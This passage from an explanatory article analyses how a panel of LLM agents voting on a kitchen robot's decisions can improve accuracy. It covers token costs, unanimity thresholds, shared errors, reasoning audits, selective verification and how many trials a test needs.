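| One model, nine runs | 85.8% | 9 | 4,357 |
| Nine models, plain vote | 87.0% | 9 | 7,381 |
| Nine models, early stopping | 87.0% | 5.8 | 4,123 |
| Nine models, weighted vote | 87.3% | 9 | 7,381 |

Early stopping saved 44% of the tokens at the same accuracy. It also allows a comparison at nearly equal token use, in which the mixed panel beat nine runs of one model by 1.2 points. The panel beat a single run of the best model by 2.2 points but used almost nine times as many tokens.

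If the agents are independent, the software can save more votes by asking one agent at a time until one answer is three votes ahead, as in the million-step puzzle. When each agent has a competence of 0.8, this rule gives the right answer 98.5% of the time after an average of 4.8 votes, while a fixed panel of nine is right 98.0% of the time. But asking agents one after another takes longer than asking them all at once, so the rule suits a robot with limited computing power better than one that must act quickly.

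### When should disagreement stop the robot?

A robot that acts only on unanimous answers makes fewer mistakes but often has to stop and ask. Three independent agents with a competence of 0.8 all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and are then right 98.5% of the time. The picture changes if on 10% of tasks all three share a false belief, as in the earlier model of a common cause:

| | Independent agents | Shared false belief on 10% of tasks |
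|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 57% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 98.5% | 81% |
| Robot acts on a wrong unanimous answer | 0.8% of tasks | 10.7% of tasks |
| Robot acts on a wrong majority answer | 10.4% of tasks | 19.4% of tasks |

Even with the shared belief, requiring unanimity nearly halves the mistakes the robot acts on. But the robot also refuses 43% of tasks, and it still makes 13 times as many mistakes as the calculation for independent agents predicts.

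Whether unanimity is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose heating a metal bowl is *C* times as bad as refusing to heat a safe one. If the answer "yes" is right with probability *P*, heating is the better choice when

$$C < \frac{P}{1-P}$$

With independent agents, a 2–1 vote for yes justifies heating only if *C* is below 4, and a unanimous yes only if *C* is below 64. With the shared belief, a unanimous yes justifies heating only if *C* is below about 4.3. If a fire in the microwave is a hundred times as bad as cold soup, three votes are not enough in either case, and the robot needs better evidence about the bowl. The robot can also require unanimity for heating but not for leaving the microwave off.

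### Reading a split vote

A good panel can still be divided. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* calculates how often at least two agents end up on each side. With 20 independent agents, each with a competence of 0.9, this happens 61% of the time, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

Once the votes are in, the margin matters more than the size of the panel. In the earlier example of 14 agents with a competence of 0.7, an 8–6 majority is right with probability 0.845, the same as if only two such agents had been asked and both had agreed.

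Agents that agree unusually often may share errors. Seven independent agents, each right with probability 0.8, are unanimous on 21% of tasks, and the shared false belief raises this to 29%. Easy tasks also produce unanimity, so a designer has to account for difficulty before blaming shared errors. A safer approach is to measure how often the winning answer is right at each vote margin on tasks with known answers, and to use those figures instead of the formula.

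### Auditing the reasoning or checking some of the votes

Voting doesn't take into account the agents' reasons for their answers. AgentAuditor, a system by Yang and colleagues at the University of Southern California, uses that reasoning to choose between answers. It merges similar reasoning steps into a tree and finds the points where the agents diverge. At those points, another model compares the next few steps of each branch for factual and logical errors and picks a branch. The audit used about 970 tokens per question, in addition to those the agents used.

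Auditing beat majority voting by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four benchmarks and four ways of organising the agents. On GSM8K, it recovered the correct answer in 65% of cases where a correct minority had been outvoted, and kept the correct answer in 97% of cases where the majority was correct. At these rates, auditing should beat voting on GSM8K as long as correct majorities are less than about 24 times as common as outvoted correct minorities.

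That condition becomes harder to meet as agents improve. Auditing added 3.3 to 4.1 points on GSM8K with Llama-3B, but only 0.4 to 0.7 with the stronger Qwen-7B. An auditor could notice that a plan leaves the microwave door open, but it can't recover an answer that no agent gave or tell from the reasoning that the scene description is wrong.

A robot can instead check some decisions with better evidence, for example by touching the bowl with a metal detector. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate which decisions to check. In this model, nine agents are each wrong 20% of the time, but on 10% of tasks a shared failure makes them wrong much more often. A check is wrong 2% of the time. The figures come from exact calculation, not from tests with LLMs:

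| Agent error rate during a shared failure | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without checks | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Share of decisions checked | 26% | 24% |
| Wrong if the checks go to close votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Wrong if the checks are random | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Wrong if the checks go where they help most | 7.9% | 6.7% |

With the milder failure, it is best to check votes with a margin of three or less. With the more severe one, that policy is worse than checking at random, because the shared failures often make every agent give the same wrong answer. Nearly a quarter of unanimous answers are then wrong, and the best policy is to check unanimous votes first.

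A check also has to fail for different reasons than the agents do. If the check is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every decision in the milder case leaves 11.8% of decisions wrong, slightly more than with no checks. Another LLM that reads the same line of text may fail together with the agents in this way.

### What to compare the panel with

A test should show whether the panel beats what the designer would otherwise use, such as the panel's best member alone. The designer should choose that member on one set of tasks and test it on another, because the top scorer's lead on any set is partly due to luck. The best of several panels should also be chosen and tested on separate sets.

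The other comparison is with a single agent that gets the same computing time, which it can use to reason for longer or to check and revise its plan. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend keeping the tasks, tools and model access the same for both, and recording accuracy, tokens and delay, including failed attempts and retries.

Much of this testing doesn't need a robot. The designer can save scene descriptions, have every agent answer each one separately ten times, and store all the answers. Ten runs are enough to spot most tasks on which an agent is usually wrong. For example, an agent that is right 20% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting more than half of ten runs right. Ten runs are too few when an agent's accuracy is close to one half.

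The designer can also use the stored answers to replay a vote with any panel size, set of weights or stopping rule, and to measure how often all the agents are wrong on the same task. Three independent agents that are each wrong on 20% of tasks would all be wrong on 0.8%, or one or two tasks in 200. If all three are wrong on 20 of the 200, they clearly share a weakness. Even if all three are never wrong on the same task in 200, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

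### How many trials a test needs

Whether the soup gets warm can only be settled in the kitchen, and there the trials add up. Suppose one agent completes 85% of tasks and the designer hopes that a panel completes 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each system needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.85\cdot 0.15 + 0.90\cdot 0.10\big)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

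trials on separate sets of tasks. At five minutes per trial, the 1,360 trials take 113 hours. A rise from 88% to 90% would need about 3,800 trials per system.

Giving both systems the same tasks from the same starting positions can shorten the test, because only tasks on which exactly one system succeeds show a difference between them. If only the panel succeeds on 8% of tasks and only the other system succeeds on 3%, about 345 tasks are enough, with one attempt by each system. Shared errors weaken a vote but make it easier to test, because the two systems then fail together more often. The test should use many different tasks rather than many repeats of a few, since the panel may help only on those few.

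### Deciding whether to add an agent

The following procedure orders these tests by the effort they require. For a yes-or-no vote with equal weights, it makes sense to add agents to an odd panel in pairs, since a single extra agent can change the result only by creating a tie.

1. Sort the robot's past failures by cause. If most come from the camera, the gripper or a wrong scene description that every agent receives, fix those first.
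2. Collect a few hundred different tasks with known answers and store ten separate answers per task from each candidate agent. Set half of the tasks aside.
3. On the other half, find the best single agent, the tasks on which it is usually wrong and the candidates that are right on those tasks. If every candidate is wrong on them, look for a new source of information, such as another sensor.
4. Choose the new agents, the voting rule and the conditions under which the robot stops and asks, and don't change them afterwards.
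5. Replay the vote on the tasks set aside, using one stored answer per agent and task. Count the tasks that the new agents rescue and the tasks that they spoil. The gain is probably real if rescues minus spoils exceeds about twice the square root of their sum. With 24 rescues and 9 spoils, the difference is 15 and the threshold 11.5, so the agents pass. With 12 and 7, they don't.
6. Give the best single agent the computing time that the larger panel would use, and compare the two on the same tasks. If the single agent does as well, use it alone.
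7. Run the robot with and without the new agents on paired tasks, and judge success by the state of the kitchen. Keep the agents if the failures they prevent are worth the extra delay, which for the battery planner was 16 seconds with three agents and a verifier.
8. Repeat the test when a base model, the prompt or the camera changes, because the errors may then fall on different tasks.
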